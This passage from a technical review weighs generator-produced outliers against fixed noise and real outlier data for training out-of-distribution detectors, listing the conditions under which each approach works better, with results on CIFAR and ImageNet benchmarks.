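Hendrycks and colleagues compared joint GAN training with training on real outliers, but only for CIFAR classifiers, because the GAN could not produce larger images stably. The published comparison on ImageNet-100, where a GAN made rejection much worse, used one of the earliest methods. Generators that produce features instead of images, such as OpenGAN's, avoid some of the difficulties of image generation, so they may not fail in the same way.

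Testing the argument for closeness would also require training the same classifier twice, once on outliers from a generator and once on outliers from a fixed rule that places them equally close to the data. None of the experiments described here includes this comparison, so a generator's lead over distant noise may come from closeness alone.

### Conditions that favour each approach

Generated outliers are most likely to tighten the region in the following conditions:

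- **The inputs have many dimensions and no suitable real outliers are available.** The $0.4^d$ calculation shows why noise rarely reaches the boundary. In OpenGAN's tests on new kinds of outlier, adding generated samples to narrow collections of real ones improved detection on both pixels and features.
- **The available outliers all come from one narrow source.** With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, joint training rejected 39.1% of LSUN scenes, compared with 10.5% after training on house numbers. Lee and colleagues tuned both methods using examples of the test outliers, however.
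- **The classifier makes confident mistakes that an adversary can find.** Hein and colleagues found that training on the worst cases near noise images removed most of the high-confidence errors that ordinary noise training had left. Joint training does not search for such mistakes, so this reason applies to ConfGAN and similar methods instead.
- **A few real examples of the expected outliers are available.** SEE-OoD rejected at least 98% of test outliers, including those from an unseen class, after training on 64 examples. The generator's share of that improvement remains unclear.

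A fixed approach is likely to be the better choice in these cases:

- **The data have few dimensions, or samples are cheap enough to cover the space.** By the Neyman–Pearson argument, uniform noise then approaches the region with the least volume, and a generator only adds the risk of collapse.
- **A large, varied and well-cleaned collection resembles the outliers expected in use.** Hendrycks and colleagues found real outliers clearly better than GAN samples, and the large gains on near outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 point the same way.
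- **A simple rule can place samples at a suitable distance from the data.** For Möller and colleagues' sine waves, such rules came within 2% of training on outliers from the true tails.
- **The images are large or have many classes, and the generator cannot model them well.** On ImageNet-100, training with a GAN lowered both the rejection rate and accuracy.
- **The classifier is already strong and the expected outliers look very different from its data.** On ImageNet-200, LogitNorm rejected 74.7% of far outliers without training on any, while the best of the methods with real training outliers in the table rejected 66.9%.
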